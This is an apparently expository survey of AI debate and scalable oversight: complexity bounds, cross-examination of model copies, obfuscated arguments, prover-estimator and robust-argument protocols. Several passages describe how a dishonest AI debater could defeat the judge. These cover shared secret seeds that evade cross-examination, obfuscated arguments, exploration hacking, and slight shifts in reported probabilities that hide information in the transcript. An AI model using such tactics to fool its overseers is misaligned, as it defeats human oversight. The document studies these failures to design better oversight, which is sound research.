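The judge reads only a constant number of bits in the encoded debates that Feigenbaum describes. This count is smaller because it excludes any bits the judge reads from the input. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a constant number is enough for a judge who tosses $O(\log n)$ coins. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, shortened the encoding. If a circuit of size $s$ can judge the ordinary debate, the length of the encoded one is within logarithmic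 factors of $s$.

### Which questions about strategies debate can settle

Given the PSPACE theorem, the classes from the earlier sections indicate what a judge can learn about strategies. Every game in the table has short rules, and plays have polynomial length in all but the last two rows. "Plain debate" means a complete-information debate before a polynomial-time judge.

| Question | Class | Consequence for a judge |
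|---|---|---|
| Does this short, fast program guarantee at least $m$ against a single opponent? | In PSPACE | Plain debate can settle it |
| Does any fast program up to a stated length guarantee at least $m$? | In PSPACE | Plain debate can settle it; the program is the first statement |
| Does any strategy guarantee at least $m$ when two players with perfect recall hide information and may randomise? | EXP-complete | Beyond plain debate unless PSPACE = EXP; private questioning of competing provers is enough |
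| Does any strategy for a team guarantee at least $m$ against an opponent with perfect recall? | NEXP-complete | Beyond plain debate unless PSPACE = NEXP; two separated, allied provers are enough |
| Can one player force a win over another who hides information, in play of unlimited length? | 2EXP-complete | Provably beyond plain debate |
| Can a team force a win in play of unlimited length? | Undecidable in general | Provably beyond plain debate |

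The negative results are about whole families of games, so debate may still settle a particular game in any row.

### A guard and an unseen attacker

A guard protects a building with a north door and a south door. On the first night, the guard picks a door by tossing a coin. On the second, the guard stays at the same door with probability $3/4$ and otherwise moves to the other. An attacker's lookout reports the guard's first position correctly four times out of five. After hearing the report, the attacker tries one of the doors on the second night. The guard sees neither the lookout nor the attacker's choice.

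Suppose Alice claims that this plan stops the attacker at least 40% of the time. Bob replies that the attacker can get in with probability 0.65. He splits this into 0.325 for when the lookout reports "north" and 0.325 for when the lookout reports "south". Alice challenges the first figure.

Bob says that after a report of "north" the attacker should try the south door, and that this succeeds in two cases. Either the guard was at the north door and stayed there (probability 0.3), or the lookout was wrong and the guard moved from south to north (probability 0.025). If Alice challenges the 0.3, the judge multiplies $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac45 \times \tfrac34$ and finds that Bob is right. The plan guarantees only 35%.

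The same method works for any plan written as a short, fast program. Bob names the attacker's moves and divides his claimed total among the possible observations, and Alice picks the part she doubts. If there are too many parts to list, they halve the range repeatedly, as in the prime count. When they reach one complete play, the judge runs the plan's program to check the play's probability. If Bob's total is too high, at least one of the parts is too high, so Alice always has a false claim to challenge.

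Both debaters see the whole transcript, but the order of Bob's statements ensures that the attacker in the game still chooses a door without knowing where the guard is. Bob has to name the attacker's door before dividing the total according to the guard's location. If he could divide the total first, he would always choose the unguarded door and could defend a total of 1.

Acting out the break-in before the judge would be less reliable. If Alice announced the guard's position first, Bob would choose the other door. The judge would also learn little about the probability of success from a single random play. Irving and colleagues describe a related problem in debates about random processes, where a dishonest debater who supplies the random events can make each step plausible while steering towards a very unlikely outcome. The judge in the guard debate avoids this problem by checking exact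 probabilities.

The judge also has to know the rules. If Alice and Bob disagreed about how often the real lookout is right, and nobody could check, debate would not settle it. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss whose result is never revealed.

### From "is this plan safe?" to "is there a better plan?"

The guard can do better by tossing a coin each night, which stops the attacker half the time. No plan guarantees more, because an attacker who ignores the lookout and picks a door at random gets in half the time whatever the guard does. In this small game, the best plan and the proof that nothing beats it can each be stated in one sentence.

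Now suppose the job lasts 100 nights and the guard learns each evening whether an alarm has gone off. There are $2^{100}$ possible alarm records, and the best plan might need different probabilities for each, so Alice can claim that a better plan exists but cannot write it down. She could reveal only the parts that Bob asks about, but then nothing would commit her to a single plan. Whether Bob says the attacker is going north or south, she could say that the plan puts the guard at that door, and the plan would look perfect in either transcript.

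Making Alice describe the guard's next move before Bob names the attacker's does not solve the problem, because she can still use what the transcript shows about the attacker's moves on earlier nights, which the guard would not know. Bob has a similar difficulty if he wants to show that no better plan exists, since the attacker's best strategy may also be too long to write down. The question is now one of the EXP-complete problems in the table, so plain debate cannot answer it in general unless PSPACE equals EXP.

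Restricting the kind of plan can make the question manageable again. If the question covers only fast programs of at most 10,000 bits, Alice writes one down as her first statement, and the debate continues as before. A "no" then means only that no such program is good enough, and a much longer plan might still be better.

Accepting an approximate answer helps if each side makes just one hidden choice, such as a guard picking one of $2^{100}$ rosters. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* places the approximate problem in a version of $\mathrm{S}_2^{\mathrm P}$, a class inside PSPACE. For a problem in this class, the side that is right can write one statement that wins whatever the other side writes. The guard's statement is the list of 3,466 options described earlier. Alice hands in the list, Bob names an attack, and the judge averages the results of the listed options against that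 attack.

These problems are even harder with teams. If two guards see different alarms and cannot talk to each other, deciding whether they have a good enough plan is NEXP-complete. Deciding whether even a single guard's short plan is safe against attackers who cannot talk to each other is coNEXP-complete, since the colouring game with randomly chosen vertices is a special case. In a plain debate, Bob could make the attackers' joint strategy look better than it is by choosing the second attacker's move based on what only the first attacker saw.

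## Cross-examination and how it extends debate to NEXP

A plain debate cannot hold Alice to a plan that is too long to write down, and people who debate in ordinary language have the same difficulty. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their research at OpenAI, describes debates about physics puzzles between people who understood the answer, before judges who did not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The aim was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In early debates, the dishonest debater often got away with ignoring questions or pretending not to understand them. Barnes and colleagues then made each round focus on a single claim from the round before, but the dishonest debater could still change what that claim meant.

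### The ambiguity problem

One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that does not make the tub overflow. An increase in the combined displacement of the ice and air would, but the combined displacement does not increase. The debater could answer a challenge to the displacement claim by saying that it referred to the ice alone, and a challenge to the spilling claim by switching to the ice and air together.

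Each argument in these debates was limited to 250 characters, which made even honest debaters ambiguous, so the judge can't just rule against ambiguity. When a phrase has only two possible meanings, one question settles which one the debater meant. The problem becomes serious when a full definition would take more text than the judge can read, because the dishonest debater then always has more than one meaning to choose from.

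### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues also give a formal version of the problem. A machine runs for $2^n$ steps (1,048,576 when $n = 20$), and its memory holds more bits than the whole debate transcript. Alice falsely claims that it finishes in state $C$. If states were short, she would write down the state halfway through, Bob would challenge one half, and they would keep splitting the disputed half until a single step remained. Here the halfway state is too long to write down, so she can only describe it loosely.

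Bob can still find a false half of Alice's story in the first round. He works out which halfway state really follows from the start. Suppose only one halfway state would lead to $C$. That state differs from the true one in at least one bit, so Bob asks Alice for that bit. If she gives the value from the true state, the second half of her story must be false. Otherwise, the first half must be false.

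After one or two more rounds, Alice has described the states at both ends of the disputed stretch loosely as well. Exponentially many precise versions of the middle state may fit some version of the state before it, and exponentially many some version of the state after it, even if none fits both. Bob can no longer identify the false half with a short list of questions, because Alice can fill in the remaining bits later to suit whichever half he challenges.

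### Questions to separate copies

Cross-examination lets a debater question separate copies of its opponent that cannot see one another's answers. The questioner asks about something the opponent wrote, and a copy of the opponent from just after it wrote that text replies without having seen anything that happened later. Barnes and colleagues limit questions and answers to 200 characters. The questioner may repeat a question about ten times and show the judge any one of the answers.

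Unlike a person, a language model can be copied by running it again with the later messages removed from its input. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a general definition of debate with cross-examination, in which both debaters and the judge may question independent copies of either debater. The judge may also read only selected parts of the transcript.

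In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask early copies whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the air as well. If the copies usually say the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually include the air, it attacks the claim that displacement increases. The honest debater can also show the judge a refusal to answer.

Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate, which doesn't know which half Bob will challenge, for bit 5 of the computation's state after step 300,000. If Alice's copies answer consistently, their answers to all such questions form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. The record must break the machine's rules somewhere, because its final state is wrong. Bob knows what the copies would say, so he can steer the debate to a faulty step in 20 rounds.

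Alice must then state the few bits involved in that step. If they match her record, the judge can see that the step breaks the rules. If they do not, Bob quotes an early copy that gave a different value. When each early copy gives the recorded value more than half the time, the probability that ten attempts all fail is below 1/1,024.

This machine makes no guesses, so it has only one correct record. If a machine can guess, many records may obey its rules, and Alice may commit to any that ends in "yes". Cross-examination can therefore test NEXP problems as well as EXP problems.

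### The colouring game as a debate

The graph-colouring game gives a shorter proof. A circuit $E$ describes a graph with $2^n$ vertices. Alice claims that the graph has a proper 3-colouring, and Bob denies it. Bob chooses two vertices, $u$ and $v$, that are joined by an edge. One copy of Alice sees only $u$, another sees only $v$, and each names a colour. The judge runs $E$ to confirm that the vertices are joined, then declares Bob the winner if the colours are the same and Alice the winner if they differ.

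Suppose first that the copies use no randomness. They all run the same program, so their answers come from a single table $f$. This makes it unnecessary to test whether they agree about the same vertex. The team version needed that test because team members might hold different tables.

If a proper colouring exists, Alice can choose one in advance and every copy can answer from it, so Bob cannot produce a clash. If no proper colouring exists, $f$ must give the same colour to some pair of joined vertices, and Bob wins by naming that pair. For $n = 20$, the judge reads two 20-bit vertex numbers and two colours, 44 bits in all, although the table has more than a million entries.

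Every NEXP problem translates into a colouring game of this kind, so debate with cross-examination can decide all of NEXP. If the roles are reversed, so that Bob claims that a colouring exists and Alice questions his copies, the debate decides coNEXP. Therefore, if both debaters can cross-examine, the judge can also decide problems outside NEXP, unless NEXP equals coNEXP.

Asking one copy about $u$ and another about $v$ has the same effect as asking a single player who forgets $u$ before hearing $v$. We can infer that this is why the result agrees with the earlier classification of games with a judge, where the complexity was also NEXP when the claimant forgets and the opponent does not.

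### A plan for the guard

In the debate about the guard who works for 100 nights, cross-examination also lets Bob test Alice's plan even if it is too long for her to write down. Bob can give a copy of Alice one alarm record and ask what the guard should do next under the plan. The copy sees nothing else, so it cannot adapt the plan to the attack that Bob has described in the main debate.

If the copies of Alice answer consistently, their answers define one fixed plan. The debaters can argue about what that plan guarantees as they did for a plan written as a short program, except that the judge asks a copy of Alice whenever it would have run the program. When there are two guards who see different alarms, each question must also specify which guard it is about.

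### Copies that answer at random

Alice's copies might toss coins. For each vertex, her program then has some probability of naming each colour, and the most common colour has a probability of at least 1/3. Now colour every vertex with its most common colour. If the graph has no proper colouring, two joined vertices must share the same most common colour, say red. Bob asks about those two vertices. If the copies use independent randomness,

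$$P(\text{both say red}) \ge \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac19.$$

The chance that 40 separate tries on this pair all miss is at most $(8/9)^{40}$, about 0.9%. An honest Alice does not need to toss coins, because her copies answer from a proper colouring and never clash, however many times Bob asks.

The true bound is better than 1/9 because the copies can also clash on other colours. In the hardest case for Bob, one copy splits its answers evenly between red and blue, and the other splits evenly between red and green. They clash a quarter of the time, so 17 tries are enough to bring the chance of missing every clash below 1%.

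### Copies that share a secret

Now suppose each pair of copies shares a random seed, a number that determines all their random choices and that Bob cannot see. Take a graph with 1,048,575 vertices in a ring and a hub vertex joined to all of them. The hub needs its own colour, which leaves two for the ring. Two colours cannot alternate all the way round a ring with an odd number of vertices, so the graph has no proper 3-colouring.

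Alice's program makes the hub blue and alternates red and green around the ring, starting at a vertex chosen by the seed. The only clash occurs where the pattern returns to its starting point. If every try uses a new seed, any pair Bob chooses clashes with probability at most 1 in 1,048,575. With forty tries per debate, Bob exposes Alice in only about one debate in 26,000.

The earlier argument fails because it multiplies the two copies' probabilities. Each ring vertex is red about half the time, but when one neighbour is red, the other is almost always green.

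If Alice had to keep one seed for the whole debate, Bob could find the clash in about 20 questions. He would ask for the colours of two distant vertices on the ring and check whether they fit the alternating pattern. He would then know which of the two arcs between them contains the clash, and could keep halving that arc. This method relies on the ring's simple shape, and Bob may have no such shortcut on other graphs.

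A shared seed lets Alice play a mixed strategy, but she still cannot be certain to win on the ring, so the seed does not affect the exact question of whether she can always win. However, a judge who watches a few tries will almost never see her lose. The two-prover proof of MIP = NEXP avoids this difficulty with polynomials, which spread any error so widely that random questions expose it, whereas in the debate Bob has to know which questions to ask.

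Copies might share a random seed even if they cannot exchange messages. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) point out that teammates can use a common signal, such as a clock, to seed a random number generator and so choose the same plan. To restore the proof, the people running a debate would have to remove every shared signal or give Bob the seed. With the seed, Alice's answers form a fixed table again, and Bob can find a clash.

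### What the debaters must know about each other

Barnes and colleagues assume that the honest debater knows how its opponent's copies will answer, or with what probabilities if they are inconsistent. They assume this because the two debaters are copies of one AI system. In the colouring debate, Bob needs this knowledge to choose a pair. He also needs the opponent's copies to answer independently, or to know any secret they share.

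A commenter on the work of Barnes and colleagues doubted that each copy knows everything the other knows, because two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters share internal activations as well as weights, so that both draw on the same computation. If that computation included the seed, the seed would no longer be secret.

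Training might even encourage such secrets, because a dishonest debater does best if its copies can predict one another but its opponent cannot predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which a team loses if its members choose different moves. All four players are copies, and neither team can coordinate in private. Teammates who randomise separately will often fail to match, so a team's best reply to any fixed opponent is for both members to always play the same move. But every move loses to another, so no pair of strategies is stable. Barnes and colleagues suspect that cross-examination likewise has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

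The rules can also hurt honest debaters whose copies sometimes make mistakes. If each copy had a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer, asking the same question ten times would give a 40% chance of at least one wrong answer, which the opponent could quote. Another reader worried about questions so obscure that honest copies might reasonably disagree.

For human debates, Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. If a debater suspects that an opponent has changed a definition, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to an earlier point, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner sees both answers and wins the debate by identifying which one came from the opponent's partner. As a reader pointed out, a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge even when nothing is wrong.

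Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. They still thought that some combination of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it.

### Cross-examination with uncertain judgements

In their work on how few bits a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination" to describe Bob pointing to one wrong step in a computation that Alice has written out. Writing out the computation commits Alice to it. Separate copies of Alice become necessary when the computation is too long for anyone to write out.

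Copies can also supply fair random numbers. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear flaw, which is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice reports that a human rater would find a certain study flawed with probability 0.75. To pick an outcome with that probability, she asks a copy of Bob for a number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.70 and 0.55 give 0.25. Because this is below 0.75, the debate continues as if a rater had found a flaw. The result is fair if at least one side chose its number uniformly at random and independently of the other's.

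Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's figure of 0.75, and the judge then asks human raters. If small changes in the raters' answers cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion, the number of ratings needed does not grow with the length of the review. That number may still be impractically large. With the protocol's constants, the judge needs about 20 million ratings if changing every rating probability by at most one percentage point changes the final probability by less than one point.

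The judge has to tolerate small errors in the reported probabilities, and a debater can exploit this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater that shifts its reports very slightly depending on a fact unrelated to the question. The shifts are too small to make it lose the debate, but together they reveal information about that fact. In their analysis, the information grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds, up to the total there is to reveal. The verdict can therefore be correct even when a debater has used the transcript for another purpose. Holland and colleagues propose checking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which limits the strategy they studied but does not guarantee that a transcript contains no hidden information.

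### Why algebraic proofs do not carry over to human judges

A judge can already decide every PSPACE problem with one untrusted prover, and every NEXP problem with two separated provers who may be allies. Neither method needs an honest opponent to expose a false claim. But both methods turn the judge's rules into polynomials, which is impossible when those rules include a person's judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) credits Irving with explaining in 2025 why this matters for AI oversight.

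Irving treats human judgement as a black box that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. The debate theorem relativises, so it holds for any such box.

Let $h(y)$ be a person's verdict on question $y$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If there are only two questions, with $h(0) = 1$ and $h(1) = 0$, the matching polynomial is $1 - y$. At $y = 40$, a point that might come up in the sum-check protocol, its value is $-39$, which the judge can work out after hearing both verdicts. But if questions are 20 bits long, the polynomial's value at a typical random point depends on the verdicts on all 1,048,576 questions. The judge also cannot ask the person for this value, because the random point does not correspond to any question that a person could understand.

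A better proof would not solve the problem, because IP = PSPACE is false when computations may consult a black box, as the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues stresses. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds that MIP = NEXP does not relativise either. IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE for almost every black box whose answers are chosen at random.

Debate avoids polynomials, so the judge only has to ask the person about ordinary cases. In the colouring game, the rule that joins two vertices can include a human verdict, such as whether two passages of a contract conflict, without changing the proof.

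| Class to decide | If the judge's rules are fully known | If the rules include a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One untrusted prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two separated provers, who may be allies | Two competing debaters who can cross-examine each other's copies |

With competing debaters, the judge is protected against a false claim only if the debater who opposes it plays well.

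### Exceptions to the rule

Irving concludes that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, but presents this only as a heuristic. The heuristic lacks an exact definition of a non-relativising result, and someone may find a counterexample. That would be welcome, since methods that use the internal workings of a computation are often more powerful than those that treat it as a black box. The heuristic also does not cover a judge that is a known program, such as one that checks formal proofs. A method that relativises may still fail, because debaters may be unable to find each other's mistakes.

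*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites a proof that no single-prover system relativises for every computation, then constructs one for robust computations, where changing a small fraction of the black box's answers does not change the result. It argues that robustness is natural when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes. One could also add redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people.

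Robustness helps because random checks are likely to find an error whenever there are enough errors to change the result. Suppose the result cannot change unless more than 1% of the answers are wrong, and a prover has committed to a list of answers. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, 500 random checks miss every error with probability below 0.7%. If no more than 1% is wrong, the result is still correct. Colouring the ring is not robust in this sense, because the result depends on one clash among more than a million edges. A second system in *How to Avoid Debate* works when the black box is a polynomial of low degree.

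Li and colleagues, who designed the October 2026 protocol for debaters with limited computing power, prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer questions on the problems they study if human judgement is a black box. They conclude that further progress requires relaxing that assumption, but they consider it implausible that anyone could do so by reading the "code" of human judgement, as the proof of IP = PSPACE would require.

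### Market making and pointers

Other training methods have theoretical bounds of the same kind. In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed a variation on debate in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model tries to find the argument that moves the person furthest from that prediction. The first model revises its prediction, and the process repeats until no argument changes it.

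*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that market making can decide every problem in EXP if the models are optimal and the person may consult the predicting model. The question is about an exponentially long computation, which is recorded in a huge table. The person asks the model about individual cells and considers only arguments that show how one cell follows from a few cells in the previous row. If the predictions for those earlier cells are correct, a wrong prediction is unstable because the second model can point out the error. This reasoning applies to each row in turn, starting from the input, so only the correct predictions are stable. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* extends this bound to three other methods in which a model helps a person, including one that trains a model to imitate a person who can consult it.

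Hubinger obtains a much larger class by allowing pointers, which are short references to texts of any length that can themselves contain pointers. A computer's memory can then be represented as a chain of pointers, and the person only has to follow the few that change at each step. With pointers, market making can decide every problem in R, the class of all problems that some program can solve. This assumes that the models can handle objects of unlimited size and that nobody can tamper with the pointers. All of Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so the methods may be able to decide more problems.

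A commenter on the original proposal argued that market making corresponds only to NP, because the person must reach the right answer from the arguments presented. If each argument can add only two numbers, market making would need 1,023 arguments to add up 1,024 numbers, whereas a debate could expose a false total in about ten rounds. The EXP proof avoids this limit by letting the person ask the model for intermediate results and accept them without seeing the supporting arguments.

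## Whether real debaters can play the strategies the theorems assume

The theorems about debate, cross-examination and market making describe what happens when everyone plays as well as possible. A person who relies on a real debate needs more than that. The argument from a complexity class to a trustworthy verdict has four premises:

- the judge applies a reliable rule that takes little time;
- the debaters play optimally, or close to it;
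- honest debating takes no more computing power than dishonest debating;
- the question has a definite answer.

If one of these fails, the wrong side can win even though the theorem is correct.

### Optimal play

Since P differs from EXP, no polynomial-time machine can solve every instance of an EXP-hard problem. A machine that played market making optimally could solve every problem in EXP, and one that played debate with cross-examination optimally could solve every problem in NEXP, so no polynomial-time machine can play either game optimally in all cases. For plain debate, the same conclusion depends on the conjecture that P differs from PSPACE.

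A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger's 2020 post, turned this into an objection with three premises. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P. At equilibrium, debate, market making and similar methods would solve such problems. The existing arguments for the safety of these methods are about equilibrium play. It follows that those arguments do not establish the safety of any system that someone could actually train. ("Solve" here means handling instances of every size at a reasonable cost, since any computer can work through small instances of a PSPACE-complete problem.)

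One reply was that the complexity classes are only an analogy. The proofs model a person as a polynomial-time algorithm, but people have different limits. Satisfiability is NP-complete in general, yet a person can solve a puzzle with fewer than ten clauses. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but no person can do it. Taken literally, the assumptions that people can solve every problem in P and that machines can solve only problems in P would imply that machines can't do anything people can't.

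Another reply was that optimal play is an idealised limit. Nobody expects training to reach it, but it is still useful to know what would happen if it did. Researchers likewise trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it would converge with unlimited data and computing power. One participant accepted that arguments about equilibrium may not carry over to real models, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

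Both replies are reasonable, but they concede that a complexity theorem alone is not enough reason to trust a trained system. They also make the details of each proof more important. In the proof for plain debate, the players narrow down a disagreement, which real debaters might do too. In several of Hubinger's proofs, a person simulates a computer one step at a time. One commenter found these proofs less convincing because nobody expects the methods to work that way in practice.

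In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. They think that systems which seem to solve hard problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Programs that beat the best people at poker and Stratego may succeed for a similar reason. In a debate, however, a dishonest opponent can help choose the cases, and may steer towards ones that look nothing like the training data.

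Training may also miss good strategies that a system could play. One key assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is a solution to exploration hacking, in which debaters fail to explore certain high-reward strategies. Debaters don't learn to answer a line of attack that neither of them tries.

### Obfuscated arguments

To play optimally, a debater has to find the false step in an opponent's argument, which can take far more work than making the argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. Both debaters know the argument contains a mistake, but neither knows where it is.

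For example, if $p$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by $p$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation does not produce a factor. Suppose Alice says that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 5 divides it and no number from 6 to 9 does. (Any composite number has a factor between 2 and its square root.) Bob knows from the remainder that at least one of these two claims is false. Because 91 is small, he quickly finds that 7 divides it and challenges the second claim.

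RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly confirm that it isn't prime, but no polynomial-time method of finding its factors is publicly known. If Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime and repeatedly halves the range of possible factors, the debate reaches a single number after about 1,024 rounds. Bob has to pick the half containing the factor every time, and his chance of doing so by guessing is about $10^{-308}$. In the debate about counting primes, Bob could always find the false half because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power.

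The judge can't just believe Bob when he says Alice's argument has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument. Every step will be correct if Alice is honest, but almost every step will be correct even if she is dishonest, so the judge can tell these cases apart only by checking a large part of the argument.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect factoring to be a problem, because Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in a short primality proof would be easy to find but a factor would be hard to find. Their physics debates worried them more, since they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. After many such choices, the debater either is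 defending something true or has a collection of false claims that together support the answer.

Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable. An expert may know the answer from experience or through concepts a layperson lacks, so an argument the layperson can follow may be one the expert never used and cannot easily check.

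They conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems for which a prover can send one written proof that a polynomial-time judge checks using coin tosses. MA lies inside PSPACE and is probably much smaller. So in the worst case, limiting the debaters removes most of what the back-and-forth of a debate was supposed to add.

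### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy is the doubly-efficient protocol, in which Alice writes out all $T$ steps of a computation, predicting a person's answer wherever the computation calls for human judgement. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks it, asking a person at most one question. Bob can always find a mistake if there is one, because he can check each step himself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater on either side needs at most a logarithmic factor more than $T$ steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. If a problem's solution is hard to find but easy to check, Alice writes it down first. When human answers are uncertain, she reports probabilities, as in the caffeine review. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have formalised the main theorem for this case in the proof checker Lean.

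The disadvantage is the length of the transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI that has learned shortcuts that people can't follow. Suppose the AI reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and each step would take another 1,000 to justify to a person. The full transcript then has a million steps. Alice could instead write out the 1,000 shortcuts and expand only the one Bob challenges, which takes 2,000 steps. But if one shortcut gives a wrong answer and neither debater knows which, Bob would have to check all of them, which again takes about a million steps.

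The same post suggests a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because Bob knows the factors, he can prove it if she is wrong. If she says she doesn't know, her answer casts doubt on her claims about RSA-2048, but only if the judge accepts that the two problems are equally hard. Nobody has found a useful general definition of when two problems are similar in this way. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, Bob could not produce even one example with a known solution.

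### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error, and the debate continues with that part.

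Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob replies that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. He therefore gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true, even though he says her overall claim is certainly false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten and Bob spreads his doubt evenly again, his error falls to one point. Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, and her reward is small if neither of them can locate the factor.

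An honest Alice needs protection too, because a dishonest Bob could cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. The protocol therefore protects only stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing. If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its parts, she can follow Bob's errors down through the parts until he contradicts himself or a person contradicts him. The rewards grow each round, so her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

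The original 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem incorrect. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each part instead.

The theorem shows that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob, using computing power comparable to hers, can keep her average reward low. "Comparable" allows for a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts at each level, which is about a billion for ten parts. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it does not ensure the right verdict on each one. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, which she must commit to first.

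The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct him, because every step requires the true answers. As in Hex, one can prove that a good strategy exists without knowing how to find it, so training would have to find it.

The protocol also covers much less than PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for problems in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that an efficient judge could check with access to human answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several gaps as open problems, including that the honest prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which part to pursue, and that the protocol has no counterarguments or cross-examination.

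### Arguments that survive a few errors

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol is simpler. Alice again divides her claim into parts, but this time she says which parts are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a part at random for further debate.

Suppose there are 300 published papers on some question, and the judge will accept a conclusion if more than half of them are sound and support it. Alice says that 200 do. If the conclusion is wrong, at most 150 do, so she has misreported at least 50 of the 200. Bob can choose one of the 200 at random and have at least a $50/200 = 1/4$ chance of picking one that she misreported, even if he doesn't know which those are.

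If Alice says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error among those 50 claims would overturn her conclusion. Bob has only a 1/50 chance of finding it if he checks one claim at random. Under the new protocol, he can reject Alice's argument because it depends on all 50 claims being correct.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, which captures the same property as $\rho$-stability. Bob gives each part a weight so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights, $\rho$, as small as possible. He then picks a part with probability proportional to its weight. If errors have changed the conclusion, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false part. In the example with 300 papers, each of the 200 claimed supporters gets a weight of 1/50 and the others get zero, so $\rho = 4$. If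 a conclusion needs all of its $q$ parts to be true, $\rho = q$.

If the argument has $d$ levels, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, this is 1/1,024, so about 4,700 debates, each ending with one human judgement, are enough to catch Alice with probability 99%. By comparison, if every claim had 300 parts, the argument would contain more than two trillion claims at the lowest level.

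Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. If a judge can only ask for human answers, and the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different, the judge needs at least $(1-2\delta)\rho^d$ questions to decide with an error probability of at most $\delta$. In the same example, a 1% error probability requires at least 1,004 questions. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge.

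The guarantee for debaters is stronger than in prover-estimator debate. It applies to every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. But Alice must still be able to answer every part of a sufficiently robust argument.

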